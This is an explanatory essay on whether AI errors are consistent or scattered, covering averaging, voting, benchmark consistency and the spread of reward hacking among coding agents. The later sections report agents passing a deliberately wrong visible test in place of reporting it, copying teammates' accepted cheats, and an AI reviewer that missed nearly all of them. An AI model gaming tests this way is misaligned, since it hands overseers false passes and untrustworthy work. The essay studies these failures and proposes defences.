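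RobertM and the researcher still disagree about how model size affects coherence. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models are equally or more coherent. The researcher replied that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But one of those was Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which didn't measure whether an entity repeats its mistakes, and the other was the test with tiny imitation optimizers. The results were mixed in the third setting, which used actual language models.

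The researchers' definition of bias also limits what their results imply about safety. Bias includes both the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. The researchers think the second gap was negligible in their tasks because these had clear correct answers. Where the training objective is badly specified, they expect the second gap to dominate the error as models improve, and they conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. A model that has learned to satisfy flawed tests could therefore fail more consistently as it becomes more capable.

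### Heuristics that fail the same way every time

Error-incoherence is not a reliable way to tell a maximizer from a heuristic policy, because a policy that follows a fixed rule can make the same error every time. The CoinRun agent ran on past the end wall every time it got there. If the correct behavior was to stop, its error-incoherence would be 0, even though it wasn't maximizing reward.

Conversely, a policy that pursues reward could fail erratically. If it acted on a different guess about its grader in each attempt, its errors would scatter even though its aim stayed the same. The errors of a policy with many competing heuristics could also scatter if small differences in wording or in its own earlier reasoning determined which heuristic it followed.

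Language models' answers can also vary less than people's. *CogGym* (2026) compared repeated answers from single models with different people's answers to the same items. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72 percent as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 percent and Claude Opus's 10 percent. In a test of values in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to differently worded versions of a question about 85 percent of the time. One of the nine models did so about 90 percent of the time, and the other eight always did.

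These studies measured how much answers vary, not how much of the error comes from that variation, so they don't contradict Hägele and colleagues. They also compared one model with many people, who naturally have different opinions. But they do show that an adaptation executer need not be erratic. A model can give the same answer across many wordings of a question just because training gave it a strong habit.

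Consistent failures are easier to find once developers test the right situation. One test with a blue pad is enough to expose the lander that always follows red ground. If it did so in only 1 percent of its attempts, there would be a 74 percent chance that 30 test landings would miss the problem (0.99³⁰ = 0.74). But an attacker who finds a consistent failure can exploit it repeatedly, as the people who beat KataGo did.

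### When scattered errors do less harm

Averaging can remove scattered errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group, variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/E, while bias stayed the same. For the model that answers A six times in ten, averaging eight answers cuts the variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and the total error from 0.80 to 0.38. Averaging does not reduce the error of the model that always answers B.

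Voting works similarly. Suppose an agent fails at random in 10 percent of its attempts. If three independent copies vote, at least two will fail only 2.8 percent of the time. But if the agent always fails on the same 10 percent of tasks, all three copies will fail on those tasks, and the vote will still be wrong 10 percent of the time.

However, averaging over several attempts can't undo an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's records. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy is often impractical for agents, because nobody can reset the world after each attempt. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per day of doing something irreversible and harmful. Even if none of them has a persistent goal, the chance of at least one such action is about 10 percent on the first day and 95 percent over a month.

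Average accuracy can hide this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four closely related versions. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the different versions.

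We can't tell from this gap alone whether the errors were scattered. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of questions correctly, and we count a family of four questions as passed only if the model gets all four right on one try each. If its errors are independent, it will pass about 0.97⁴, or 89 percent, of the families. If it always misses the same 3 percent of questions, and no two are in the same family, it will fail 12 percent of the families and pass 88 percent. The pass rates are almost the same, but retrying would help only in the first case.

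Other results suggest that at least some of the errors were systematic. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

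Using different models for the vote may not make the errors independent either. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on 160 problems that involved inferring an explanation. The models tended to fail on the same problems as people. People were right 48.7 percent of the time on problems where at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6 percent of the time where at least three quarters succeeded. A vote among the models would confirm the mistake on problems that most of them get wrong.

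### Errors that spread between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up mistakes from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one incorrect visible test that correct code would always fail. The agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

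Seven percent of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of each member's code, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same in both cases.

If four agents each had an independent 7 percent chance of cheating, all four would cheat in about one run in 42,000. Suppose instead that one agent goes first with a 7 percent chance of cheating, and the other three each have a 94 percent chance of copying an accepted cheat. All four then cheat in 5.8 percent of runs, about 2,400 times as often. A developer who tested single agents and assumed independence would greatly underestimate how often all four cheat.

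Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent.

Vaid suggests that agents take the word "accepted" as permission, and also that they learn a working method from the record. There is evidence for both. When the record was empty, single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases if told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 if not told. But agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, perhaps because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. A reward-seeker and an agent with a habit of following its teammates might respond to an accepted cheat in the same way, so the experiments don't settle which of these the agents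 were.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated, and didn't mark any code as accepted. On one problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

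The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. It is unknown how often such a chain starts by itself in real deployments.

Whether honest agents could stop the spread depended heavily on timing. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before it accepts the code.
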